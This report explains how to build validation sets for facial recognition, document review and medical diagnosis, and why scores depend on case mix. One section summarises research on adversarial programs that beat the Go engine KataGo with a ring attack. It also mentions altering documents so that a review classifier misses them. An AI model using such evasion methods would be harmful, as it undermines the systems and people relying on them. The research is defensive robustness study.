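# Choosing a validation set for facial recognition, handwriting analysis and medical diagnosis

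## What a validation set is and what a score on it shows

A validation set is a collection of cases with known answers, used to measure how often a finished system is right. For facial recognition, the cases are photographs of people whose identities are already known. For handwriting analysis, they are pages by known writers, and for medical diagnosis, they are patients whose illness doctors have diagnosed by other means. The tester runs the system on every case, compares its answers with the known ones and reports the share that match.

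Someone has to choose those cases. The developer of a Go program can keep playing new test games, but faces are photographed in different light and from different angles, and patients differ from one hospital to another. The choice of cases can change the score more than switching to a different system does, and a reader told only that a system is "95% accurate" can't tell what kinds of cases it was tested on.

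### Training, tuning and held-out cases

*Training, test, and validation sets*, Guerzhoy's slides for a university course on visual computing, uses a face detector as its example. The developer has 10,000 images, knows which of them show faces, and wants a program that will sort new images correctly. One very bad program stores all the faces in the collection and answers "face" whenever an image is identical to a stored one. This program is right every time on the images it stores but useless on anybody else's face. The developer can discover this only by building the program from some of the images, called the training set, and trying it on others.

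A better detector derives a small number of standard patterns from the training faces. It rebuilds each new image as a mixture of those patterns and classifies the image as a face if the rebuilt version is close enough to the original. The developer has to choose how many patterns to use and how close the match must be, and can do so by trying various settings and keeping the best. If the developer tries them on the same images that supply the final score, the chosen settings will suit those particular images and the score will be too high. The developer therefore tries settings on a separate group of images, the tuning set, and takes the final score from held-out cases, which have known answers and played no part in building the system. With 10,000 images, the split might be 6,000 for training, 2,000 for tuning and 2,000 held out.

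"Validation" often means different things in machine learning and medicine. Guerzhoy, like many machine-learning textbooks, calls the images used for tuning the "validation set" and the held-out images the "test set". Medical researchers use "validation" to mean testing the finished model, as Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*. From here on, "validation set" has the medical sense of the cases used to measure how well a finished system works, and "tuning set" means the cases used to choose its settings. Collins and colleagues point out that "validated" sounds like approval but means only that somebody tested the model, and many tested models still perform poorly.

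### From the score to the population

Write $f$ for the detector, $x_i$ for an image in the validation set and $y_i$ for its known answer. Let $\ell$ be a rule that counts errors, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average error on a set of $n$ cases is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

A detector that gets 100 of 2,000 held-out images wrong has an average error of 5%. That is a fact about 2,000 images whose answers everybody already knew. What a user cares about is the expected error, the average over all the cases in some population $P$:

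$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X),\, Y)\big].$$

Nobody can compute the expected error directly, because it covers cases nobody has collected. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives three conditions that together allow the average error to be used as an estimate of it.

The cases must be independent of the model. The program that stores faces violates this completely, but milder violations matter too. Collins and colleagues used samples of various sizes from the records of 20,207 patients in a trauma trial to build models that predict death within 28 days. They measured how well each model separated patients who died from those who survived, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model built on all the data scored 0.815. When they built models on small samples and tested them on the same patients, the scores ranged from 0.7 to just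 under 1 and were much too high on average.

The cases must also be independent random draws from the population of interest. Freiesleben and Zezulka observe that there is no direct test of this assumption. It serves as a guide for collecting data, and it limits which population the score is informative about.

A validation set must also contain enough cases. With 10,000 cases, the 95% confidence interval for a measured accuracy extends at most about one percentage point either way. With 100 cases and a measured accuracy of 90%, it extends about six points either way, so the result is compatible with either a fairly poor system or a very good one.

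These conditions are sufficient but, as Freiesleben and Zezulka say, not strictly necessary. For instance, an estimate can still be valid when there is some dependence between the model and the cases, but its margin of error grows, so the tester needs more cases.

### What a random split secures

Developers usually get their held-out cases by shuffling the collection they already have and setting part of it aside. Suppose the 10,000 images are all portraits from one photographer's studio. The 2,000 that the developer sets aside are a random sample, the detector is independent of them, and there are plenty of them. All three conditions hold, but only for portraits from that studio.

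Now a railway company wants to run the detector on its platform cameras at night. Write $C$ for the population behind the collection and $T$ for the target population, meaning all the cases the system will meet in the use for which somebody claims success. Then

$$R_T(f) = \hat{R}(f) + \big[R_C(f) - \hat{R}(f)\big] + \big[R_T(f) - R_C(f)\big].$$

The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks as the validation set grows. The second bracket comes from the difference between studio portraits and platform camera images. Adding more studio portraits doesn't change it, and its size can't be estimated from the shuffled collection. Reducing it requires choosing cases that resemble the target, which means knowing what the target contains and in what proportions. This is the hard part for faces, handwriting and patients, and most of the rest of this report is about it.

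Collins and colleagues object to calling the two parts of a split medical dataset independent, as researchers often do when no patient appears in both, because both parts come from the same source. They call an evaluation within the development data "internal validation" and reserve "external validation" for new data from a different source. Even new data help little if researchers chose them for convenience. With a random split, a researcher who dislikes the result may also be tempted to reshuffle the data until it improves.

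### Arguing from a score to a wider claim

People rarely want a score for its own sake. They want to conclude that a system can recognise faces, or that a hospital should buy it. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that a score never supports such a conclusion alone. They write the inference as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

where $M(F)$ is the measured performance of a set of models, $I$ is the conclusion and $A$ stands for the added assumptions that carry one to the other. The idea comes from psychological testing, where an intelligence test yields a number and the argument is over what the number entitles anyone to believe. On this view validity belongs to an interpretation of the score. The same validation set can support one claim perfectly well and give no support to another.

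Their procedure has four steps:

1. State the intended inference exactly, including its scope.
2. List the conditions under which it would be valid.
3. Collect evidence for and against each condition, such as scores for subgroups or results from other studies.
4. Cut the claim down to what the evidence supports, then go through the steps again with the narrower claim.

One of Freiesleben and Zezulka's worked cases is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, in which 160 models competed to predict how American teenagers would be doing at 15, from surveys of their families since birth. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.19 for school grades. These scores are sound for the challenge's own data, because the organisers took the answers from a survey wave they had not yet released, so no team could have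 fitted its model to them. The scores would show that such outcomes are inherently unpredictable only if there were enough data and the survey recorded the features that matter. The challenge had 4,242 families against 12,942 recorded features, and later interviews revealed influences that the survey had missed, such as one girl's strong network of support outside her immediate family. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore claim only that predictions from the data typically available will probably be poor, particularly for young people in marginalised groups.

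The framework treats the decision to use a system as a further inference with its own conditions. The rule for acting on the scores must reflect what is at stake, treat subgroups fairly and avoid harmful effects on the wider system. An accurate score does not show that the rule meets any of these conditions. The framework does not specify how much evidence is enough, and those who proposed it concede that it can look abstract until someone applies it. Its practical use is to make people state their assumptions so that critics can challenge the weakest one.

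### Using the same set again and again

A validation set can also lose its independence gradually through repeated use. Suppose a team builds twenty detectors, each right 90% of the time in the population, and runs them all on the same 1,000 held-out images. The scores will differ by chance, and if the detectors' mistakes are independent, the best score will be close to 92%. A team that reports this score overstates its detector's accuracy by nearly two points without being dishonest, because it has in effect used the validation set as a tuning set. The same thing could happen on a much larger scale when a whole field works on one public set for years and every group builds on whatever scored well before.

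In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues set out to measure how much repeated use of a validation set distorts the scores on it. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and researchers had been comparing programs on its validation images for most of a decade. Recht and colleagues built a new version of that validation set. They returned to the photo site Flickr, took images uploaded during a similar period, and paid online workers to pick out those that matched each class, using instructions and screens modelled on the originals. At least ten workers looked at each image. The new set contained 10,000 photographs, ten per class. They also built a smaller new set for CIFAR-10, another widely used collection.

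Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%. Yet the ranking barely moved: that model slipped to third place, the one in 21st place stayed there, and so did the one in 64th. On ImageNet the new accuracy followed the old along a nearly straight line,

$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2\%,$$

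so that a lead of ten points on the old images became a lead of about eleven on the new ones.

Later models lost slightly less accuracy on the new images than earlier models did. If the old set had been overused, they should have lost more, because they had been through more rounds of selection on it. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs must be a little harder, despite their care. They admit that reuse could still have caused a similar loss in every model, which their experiment would not detect.

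They also showed that a small change in how images are selected can make a set harder or easier. They built three versions of the new set from the same pool of Flickr candidates and checked the labels by hand each time. They changed only the rule for choosing images, which was based on the share of workers who had picked each one.

| Rule for choosing images | Average share of workers who picked the image | Average change in accuracy from the original set |
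|---|---|---|
| Match the original set's distribution | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Any image that at least 70% picked | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most-picked images per class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The rules differ by about 14 points, as much as separated nearly all the neural networks in the study from one another.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traces most of the gap in difficulty between ImageNet and its matched version to noise in the matching. Ratings from ten workers give only a rough estimate of how recognisable an image is. Most raw Flickr candidates are poor examples of their class, so a high rating for one is often due to chance. An ImageNet original with the same rating has already been filtered once, so its rating is more likely to be accurate. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers, the workers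 picked the originals as examples of their class 85.2% of the time and the supposed matches 80.7%. Correcting for this left only 3.6 points (±1.5) of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained.

The scoring may also explain some of the drop, because many photographs show several objects but the usual score accepts only one label. In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) found more than one valid label on about 48% of the new images and only 16% of the old. When they counted any valid label as right, the drop across 315 models narrowed from between 6 and 14 points to between 0 and 11. Some of the difference between 48% and 16% may come from how the labels were counted, because the two figures come from separate relabelling efforts. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the old images in *Doomed to Re-Annotate,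 Forever* and found several labels on 33.3% of them. The gap in scores has persisted, with 36 models in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) averaging 72% on the new images and 79% on the original validation images.

Freiesleben and Zezulka apply their four steps to ImageNet and conclude that a model that beats another there will probably beat it on other image collections too, but its error rate on those collections may be very different. The ranking is enough for tracking progress in a research field, but a hospital or a court usually needs the error rate itself. Even the ranking is reliable only when the set is large and the models' scores are not too close. In the Fragile Families Challenge, when researchers redrew the evaluation cases at random from the same families, the winner for predicting school grades changed more than half the time.

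## Why game-playing and document review are easy to check

A system is easy to check when the tester can sample cases from the population in which people will use it and, with little effort, get a verdict that everybody accepts on each one.

Two Go or chess programs can play a thousand new games overnight, and the rules determine who won. If one program wins 600 of the 1,000 games, the 95% confidence interval for its win rate against that opponent is about 57% to 63%, and more games would narrow it. New games also avoid the overuse that worried researchers about ImageNet, because nobody can tune a program to games that haven't been played yet. Testers do have to vary the openings, because two programs that always pick the same move in the same position would otherwise repeat the same game.

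Lawyers have a similar advantage when they search for documents. In many lawsuits each side must hand over the documents relevant to the other's requests, and a large company may hold millions of emails. Reading them all costs too much, so lawyers use technology-assisted review, in which a program learns from documents that lawyers have labelled and predicts which of the others are relevant. The whole collection is available before the review begins, so a random sample from it is a sample from the target population, and the gap between $R_C$ and $R_T$ that affected the railway company's face detector is zero. A lawyer can determine whether a sampled document is relevant by reading it.

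Without such a check, people can be badly wrong about how much they have found. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment in which lawyers and paralegals ran keyword searches on documents about a train accident near San Francisco. They stopped when they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, but across 51 topics they had found an average of 20%. Of the documents they retrieved, 79% were relevant, which may have made the searches look better than they were.

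### Estimating what a review missed

In a hypothetical collection of 100,000 documents, the program ranks them by how likely they are to be relevant, and lawyers read from the top while their decisions feed back into the ranking. They stop when hardly any of the top-ranked documents are relevant. By then they have read 12,000 documents, marked 9,000 as relevant and rejected 3,000. The 9,000 relevant documents go to the other side as the produced pile, and the 88,000 unread documents form the discard pile.

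The lawyers want to know their recall, the share of all relevant documents that they found. They have found 9,000, but they don't know how many remain in the discard pile. So they draw 1,500 documents from it at random, and a lawyer reads them and finds 15 relevant ones. The share of relevant documents in the discard pile is called elusion, and the estimate here is

$$\hat{e} = \frac{15}{1{,}500} = 1\%.$$

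One per cent of 88,000 is 880, so the review missed about 880 relevant documents. With $F$ for the number found and $D$ for the size of the discard pile,

$$\widehat{\text{recall}} = \frac{F}{F + \hat{e}D} = \frac{9{,}000}{9{,}000 + 880} \approx 91\%.$$

Another sample of 1,500 might have contained 10 or 20 relevant documents. The 95% interval for elusion runs from about 0.56% to 1.64%, or roughly 490 to 1,450 missed documents. With those numbers, the formula gives a recall between about 86% and 95%. The lawyers get this estimate by reading 1,500 documents instead of 88,000.

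A low elusion figure alone is not evidence of a good review. Grossman and Cormack imagine a review that discards every document in a collection where 1% are relevant. Its elusion is 1% and 99% of its decisions are correct, but its recall is zero. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, a 2026 article by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, gives a less extreme example. (Three of the five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software.) In a collection of a million documents, 100,000 are relevant. The review picks out 100,000 documents, of which 55,000 are relevant. The other 45,000 relevant documents are among the 900,000 it leaves out, so its elusion is 5% but its recall is only 55%.

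The team should also avoid using one sample both to decide when to stop and to report the result. Lewis, Yang and Frieder (2021), in *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews*, consider a team that draws a random sample before it starts and stops as soon as the review has turned up half of the relevant documents in the sample. The team tests its estimate again and again and stops the first time it is high enough, which will often be when chance has pushed it above the truth. In their simplest case, with a large collection and $n$ relevant documents in the sample, the expected recall at that point is about

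$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n}{n+1}.$$

This is 45% for a sample with 10 relevant documents and 49.5% for one with 100. Picking the best of twenty detectors on one validation set produces the same kind of bias. Lewis and colleagues correct it with a stopping rule that requires at most one more relevant document from the sample. A team can also draw a new sample after stopping.

### When relevant documents are rare

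Ahmadia and colleagues give another example in which a sample of 1,500 is much less informative. A collection of 500,000 documents contains about 10,000 relevant ones, or 2%. The review picks out 8,500 documents, and a sample of 1,500 from the remaining 491,500 contains 10 relevant ones. The estimated recall is 67%, with a 95% interval from 41% to 83%. The interval should be even wider, because the calculation treats the figure of 10,000 as exact when it came from an earlier sample.

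The size of the discard pile explains most of the difference from the first example. In that example, the pile was about ten times as large as the number of documents found, so a small error in elusion changed the estimate of missed documents by a few hundred. Here the pile is nearly 58 times as large, so the same error changes the estimate by thousands. Lawyers often quote 385 as the sample size that gives a margin of error of plus or minus five points. Ahmadia and colleagues explain that for recall this means 385 *relevant* documents. With 2% relevant, a random sample would need more than 19,000 documents to contain that many.

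If a random sample of $n$ documents contains no relevant ones, the lawyers can still be 95% confident that elusion is below about $3/n$. For a sample of 300, that limit is 1%. In the 88,000-document discard pile, this means at most about 880 missed documents, which may be good enough. In the pile of 491,500, it allows more than 4,900, about half of all the relevant documents in the collection.

### Mistakes outside the discard pile

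The estimate of 91% also assumed that the lawyers were right about all 12,000 documents they read. Suppose a second lawyer samples those documents and finds that 90% of the ones marked relevant are relevant, and that 20% of the rejected ones should have gone to the other side. The produced pile then holds 8,100 relevant documents, with 600 more among the rejected and 880 in the discard pile. Recall is 8,100 out of 9,580, or about 85%.

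With less careful reviewers, the error can be far larger. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association for specialists in this kind of work, gives an invented example with five million documents. Reviewers mark 250,000 as relevant and reject 750,000, and nobody reads the remaining four million. A sample from the unread documents alone gives a recall of 76%. Samples from all three piles give 37%, because 40% of the rejected documents turn out to be relevant. Those 300,000 missed documents outnumber the ones the reviewers correctly marked as relevant.

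Real reviews show gaps of this size too. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024) compared the two ways of estimating recall on documents from Irish litigation. ACEDS quotes five of its results, in which checking the discard pile alone gave estimates 16 to 36 percentage points higher than sampling every pile. In the worst case, the estimates were 91% and 55%. These may be the most striking results, since the person who selected them advises plaintiffs, who usually want stricter checks. But checking only the discard pile does bias the estimate upward, because it counts irrelevant documents as finds and ignores relevant ones that reviewers rejected.

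Grossman and Cormack, who were also among the five authors of the Irish comparison, recommend a combined sample of 2,400 documents:

| Pile | Sample | What the sample estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Documents marked relevant | 400 | How many really are relevant |
| Documents that reviewers read and rejected | 400 | How many relevant ones the reviewers missed |
| Documents that nobody read | 1,600 | How many relevant ones the program missed |

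Someone shuffles the three samples together, and a lawyer reads them without knowing which pile each document came from. A lawyer who knows that every document has already been rejected will tend to reject more of them. American judges have ordered these three-part samples in several large cases, including one about insulin prices in 2025.

If the company ran a keyword search before the review and set aside every document without the chosen words, those documents make up a fourth pile, which needs its own sample. Losses compound from stage to stage. If the keywords, the program and the reviewers each catch 85% of the relevant documents that reach them, the whole process finds 61% of all the relevant documents. If each catches 70%, it finds only 34%.

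### Disagreement about relevance

Nobody disputes who won a game of chess, but good lawyers often disagree about whether a document is relevant. According to Grossman and Cormack, studies of repeated reviews suggest that when two equally competent teams read the same documents, each team marks as relevant at most about 70% of the documents that the other does. A careful human review of every document would therefore score at most about 70% recall when measured against another team's answers.

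A recall figure is therefore hard to interpret unless we know who judged the sample. Even a poor review has 100% recall when scored against its own decisions. A score of 70% against an independent team may be about as good as human reviewers can achieve unaided, but the same score from a check that reuses the original decisions could come from a much worse review. Two reviews are comparable only if the same independent reader has judged both.

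Grossman and Cormack suggest a way around this. Two equally qualified teams read the same sample, with one team's answers counted as correct and the other team serving as a control. If the review under test agrees with the first team at least as well as the control team does, it is about as good as a human reading of every document. The comparison allows for ordinary disagreement between reviewers, so it doesn't require perfect answers. As of 2020, they knew of nobody who had tried it, perhaps because it doubles the cost of reading the sample.

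Ahmadia and colleagues propose a remedy that takes less work. The lawyer first judges the sample without seeing the original decisions, then rechecks every document where their judgment differs from the original and may change their answer, logging each change. This catches careless mistakes, but the original decisions may also sway the lawyer who is supposed to be checking them.

Recall also counts every relevant document equally. Suppose that all 880 missed documents in the first example concern one secret agreement between the company and a supplier. Recall would still be 91%, but the other side would lose its case. *Vulnerabilities in Discovery Tech* (Guha, Henderson and Zambrano, 2022) describes how this could happen when lawyers train one program for two requests. If most of the relevant documents concern the first request, the program may learn to find those and miss almost all of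 those for the second, while the overall figures still look fine. Grossman and Cormack therefore advise reading the missed documents in the sample for anything new or important, and searching the discard pile for kinds of document that the review may have excluded.

### Reviews by language models

Lawyers now also use large language models for this work. They write a prompt describing what counts as relevant, and the model classifies each document and gives reasons. Since nobody has to label thousands of training documents first, lawyers can test the model before they pay for the full review. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend refining the prompt on a small set of documents, then using a separate random sample of about 1,000 to measure recall and precision, the share of documents marked relevant that really are. If the results are good enough, the team runs the model on the whole collection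 and checks the final results on another sample. The person who writes the prompt should not see the documents in the test sample. A change to the prompt, the model or the collection may require a new test.

In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of document review by people and by a language model, using 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid manufacturer Mallinckrodt. A document counted as relevant only if it bore on compliance with American rules on drug marketing and controlled substances, so mentioning opioid sales was not enough. A team of 24 people reviewed the collection with a ranking program, and Relativity's language-model tool classified the same documents separately. An expert then read a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either set of decisions and found 73 relevant.

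Keeling, in *Results Are In*, gives the main results of the study, of which he was an author, on Relativity's own website:

| | Language model | Human team with ranking program |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88% | 64% |
| Precision | 29% | 39% |
| Working time | 18 hours | 1,123 hours |

The sample had only 73 relevant documents, so the 95% intervals for recall are wide, at roughly 78% to 93% for the model and 53% to 74% for the team. They don't overlap, so the model's lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The model's higher recall came with more irrelevant documents among those it marked as relevant.

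The human team had also run the usual check on its discard pile of unread documents, found nothing relevant, and reported a recall of 100%. The expert's sample put the team's recall at 64%, because reviewers had read relevant documents and rejected them. A sample of unread documents can't reveal those mistakes. Cameron concludes in *Gen AI TAR* that a check has to cover the people and the program together.

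Cameron also gives reason to doubt the expert's own reading. After the blind test, the expert reviewed 151 documents that he had called irrelevant and the model had called relevant, this time seeing the model's reasons. He changed ten of them to relevant. If those changes were right, he had originally found at most 73 of 83 relevant documents, or 88%, about the same share as the model. If they were wrong, the model's fluent explanations had persuaded him to change correct answers. We can't tell which from the study, because no second expert judged the disputed documents. Nobody re-examined his "relevant" calls in the same way either, so the second review could only add relevant documents, and only ones the model had already flagged.

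In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues tested the same tool on 1,600 documents from a company's past legal matter. They report 89% recall and 85% precision, measured against human reviewers' coding. These figures measure agreement with people who also make mistakes, and a relevant document that both the reviewers and the model missed would not count against either. The Mallinckrodt result is better evidence of what each method misses, because the expert judged a fresh random sample, but it comes from one collection and one demanding definition of relevance.

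### The choice of opponent in Go

The result of a Go game is certain, but a program's win rate depends on its opponent. KataGo is a freely available Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. That program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

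Human amateurs could easily beat the attacker, but it beat KataGo by leading it to build a large ring of connected stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo did not detect the threat until it was too late. The method also worked against other leading Go programs that the attacker had never trained on. A human expert learned it and beat such programs without a computer's help.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, from 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to repair the weakness. One trained the program on positions that people had constructed to show the ring attack. Another repeatedly trained a new attacker and then trained the program to resist it. The third replaced the program's neural network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defended program, mostly with variations on the ring attack.

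A tester could have run a million games between KataGo and ordinary strong opponents without learning any of this. The tester would have measured a precise win rate against a population that contained no such attacker. That population is the right one if the program's users are hobbyists who want a practice partner. If somebody has a reason to make the program lose, the tester has to include opponents who are trying to find its weaknesses, and even then can only report on the attacks those opponents found.

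The same problem can arise in a lawsuit. Guha and colleagues point out that someone could try to hide a document by altering its text so that a program would misclassify it. A random sample of 1,500 documents from a discard pile of 88,000 has less than a 2% chance of including it.

### The two requirements in all five tasks

Game-playing and document review are easy to check on ordinary cases because a tester can sample them freely and get a verdict without much trouble. For facial recognition, the main difficulty is getting representative cases. A railway company can ask volunteers to walk past a camera and will know who each of them is, but before it installs the system it can't sample the passengers, crowds and weather that the cameras will record. A hospital testing a diagnostic system on its own patients has their records, but the accepted answer may require a biopsy or months of follow-up,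 and even then doctors may disagree. Handwriting analysis can lack both representative cases and easy verdicts, depending on whether the task is to read the words or to identify the writer.

| Task | Is there a stock to sample? | Is the verdict cheap? | Which requirement fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go and chess | Yes. Programs can play new games at will, though the tester must choose the opponents. | Yes. The rules settle the result. | Neither, unless opponents are looking for weaknesses |
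| Document review | Yes. The lawyers hold the whole collection. | Mostly. A lawyer reads the document, but another may disagree. | Neither, though rare documents make estimates wide |
| Facial recognition | No. Future images will differ in light, angle, camera and crowd. | Yes for volunteers, no for strangers in a crowd. | The stock |
| Handwriting analysis | No. Nobody has a list of the writers and documents that will turn up. | Often yes for reading clear words. For authorship, only if somebody knows who wrote the page. | The stock, and also the verdict when authorship is in dispute |
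| Medical diagnosis | Partly. A hospital has its past patients but not those of other hospitals. | No. The answer may need invasive tests, long follow-up or several specialists. | The verdict, and also the stock when the system moves to another hospital |

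## Deciding which cases the set must contain

If there is no stock of cases to sample, the tester has to work out what the set should contain before collecting it. The steps go in this order:

1. State the claim that the score has to support: which decision the system will make, about whom, where and from which inputs.
2. List the operating conditions that could change the error rate.
3. Estimate how often each condition occurs in use.
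4. Sample cases to match, with enough in each condition to give a usable score.
5. Report the score for each condition separately, alongside any overall score.

Starting at step 4 with whatever data are available can make the results hard to interpret. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from self-driving cars. Companies testing these cars on California's public roads had to report their mileage and how often the automated driving disengaged. These figures are not a sound basis for ranking the companies, because each company chose its own vehicles, routes and testing strategy. A low disengagement rate could reflect either a good car or an easy road.

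### Stating the claim

Suppose a railway company wants the staff door of a depot to open by facial recognition. A usable claim would be that the system recognises the depot's employees as they arrive for work by comparing one image from the camera at the door with staff photographs up to five years old. Every part of that claim affects which cases the tester should collect. The age of the photographs, for example, matters because faces change. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for such tests, therefore requires the time between the stored image and the new one to match the time between them in use.

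Lin and colleagues argue that the conditions of use are "part of the claim itself" rather than a qualification to add afterwards. If the company leaves them out, nobody can check a score of 98%, because nobody knows which cases it is supposed to cover.

In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) define the term as estimating how well a model works in the population and setting where doctors will use it. Their example is T-MACS, which predicts whether a patient who arrives at an emergency department with chest pain is having a heart attack. Its developers built it on data from one Manchester hospital and tested it at others in the city. If a London hospital wants to use T-MACS, somebody has to test it on London patients. A later test in Australia and New Zealand is useful to hospitals there but offers little evidence for Manchester or London. For use across the UK, researchers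 would need to test the model in many hospitals and measure how much the results vary. If they vary little, hospitals outside the sample can have some confidence in the model too.

Sperrin and colleagues conclude that nobody should call a model "validated" without saying for whom and where. They also conclude that external validation is sometimes unnecessary. If the Manchester hospital builds a model on a large number of its own patients and plans to use it only there, an internal validation may be more informative than a test in another city, provided the researchers correct for overfitting and check the results across time periods and groups of patients. Even then, the hospital will use the model on patients who arrive after the test, so the two populations will always differ somewhat.

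### Listing the conditions

Light, angle, distance, camera, clothing and the age of the stored photograph could all affect recognition at the depot door, and the company can't study them all. Mansfield and Wayman (2002), in *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices*, describe four ways to treat a factor. The tester can vary it deliberately and record its effect, keep it constant, let it vary at random, or ignore it. At the depot, the tester might vary the light and the angle, use only the camera model the company plans to buy, test employees in random order and ignore the colour of their jackets. ISO/IEC require testers to decide which factors to control before they collect data, and suggest a small pilot test to find which factors matter.

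Keeping a factor constant makes it easier to see why two systems performed differently, but it limits what the result applies to. If the tester photographs everyone at noon, the light can't explain why one system did better, but the company doesn't learn how well either system works for the early shift.

The people in the test are also part of its conditions. Volunteers are often easier to recruit than a random sample, but ISO/IEC warn that people with disabilities may be under-represented among them. Mansfield and Wayman say the same may be true of people with regular jobs and those who most strongly object to the technology. Bored volunteers may also experiment with the camera or become careless, which makes them a poor guide to how employees who just want to get to work will behave.

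Some of these choices are moral as well as technical. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) includes the choice of data for measuring performance among the decisions that rest on assumptions about which errors and risks are acceptable. The door camera films employees in wheelchairs from an unusual angle. If three of the 600 employees use wheelchairs, the camera could fail to recognise them every time and average accuracy would fall by only half a percentage point, so someone has to decide in advance to look at their results separately. The EU's AI Act requires the documentation for a high-risk system to give its accuracy for relevant groups as well as overall.

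### How the case mix changes the score

Let $p_c$ be the share of cases in condition $c$ and $s_c$ the system's score in that condition. The overall score is

$$S = \sum_c p_c\, s_c .$$

The $s_c$ depend on the system, but whoever assembles the validation set determines the $p_c$. The following invented example has two systems and two depots. At the first depot, employees use an indoor entrance under a lamp, and nearly all face the camera. At the second, they come through an open yard, often before dawn, and many walk past the camera without looking at it.

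| Condition | System X | System Y | Share at the indoor entrance | Share at the yard gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good light, facing the camera | 99.5% | 98% | 90% | 30% |
| Dim light | 95% | 97% | 8% | 40% |
| At an angle | 80% | 90% | 2% | 30% |
| **Overall, system X** | | | **98.75%** | **91.85%** |
| **Overall, system Y** | | | **97.76%** | **95.2%** |

X scores about one point higher than Y at the indoor entrance, but Y scores more than three points higher at the yard gate. X's score drops by nearly seven points from one depot to the other, although the program is the same. A company that tested both systems indoors and installed the higher scorer at the yard gate would have bought the worse system for that site.

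The formula also shows how accurately the company needs to know the shares. X is 1.5 points better than Y in good light, two points worse in dim light and ten points worse at an angle, so X wins overall only if

$$1.5\,p_{\text{good}} > 2\,p_{\text{dim}} + 10\,p_{\text{angle}} .$$

If dim light stays at 8%, Y overtakes X once angled images exceed about 10.6% of the total. The company estimates 2% for the indoor entrance, so even a large error in that estimate would leave X ahead. An estimate close to the threshold, such as 9% or 12%, would need a more careful count.

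To estimate the shares, the company can put a camera at the door and have someone classify a random sample of the images. The sample should cover the whole year, because a week in June would contain too few dark mornings. If the door doesn't exist yet, the company can try the lowest and highest plausible shares in the formula and see whether the same system performs best with both.

Real results can shift just as much. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) tests a model that classifies small images of bowel tissue into nine types. One validation set contained 200 images of each type, although some types are up to four times as common as others. On one measure of accuracy, the model scored 0.18 on this balanced set and 0.32 on the remaining 4,921 images from the same source. One of the study's conclusions reversed when the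 researchers checked it at the natural frequencies.

The case mix also includes the proportion of cases with each known answer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention a skin cancer app that claimed "99.8% accuracy". If one mole in 500 were a melanoma, a program that always answered "no melanoma" would also be 99.8% accurate. The severity of patients' disease can affect the score too.

Reporting every condition separately avoids most of these problems, provided that the measure doesn't depend on the mix. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) studies programs that decide whether two company names belong to the same corporate family. The study first used $F_1$, a common measure that combines precision and recall. In one group of test cases, 97.3% of the pairs belonged together, and in another only 10.2% did. A program that always answered "yes" would score 98.6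 in the first group and 18.5 in the second. The study therefore reported recall for each group, which depends only on the pairs that really belong together.

### Sets that mirror use and sets that do not

A validation set with the same mix of cases as the target population is the right one for estimating how often the system will be correct at a particular place. Its average can mislead anyone whose usual conditions are rare in that population. For an employee with a back injury who always approaches the indoor entrance at an angle, system X is correct 80% of the time, whatever its average accuracy.

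In a balanced set, each condition has the same number of cases. A higher average score on such a set is evidence that a system performs better across the listed conditions, if each matters equally. Weighting them equally can be sensible for a developer who doesn't know where customers will install the product. But the result depends on how the tester divides the conditions. If there are three conditions, splitting "at an angle" into "from the left" and "from the right" would give angled images half the weight instead of a third.

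*Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?* (2026), a study of ways to reduce the computation that image-reading models need, reports two averages. One gives the easy, medium and hard groups of examples equal weight, and the other weights them by their share of each dataset. Those shares depend on what the dataset's makers happened to collect, so even the second average may be a poor guide to how well a model will perform in actual use.

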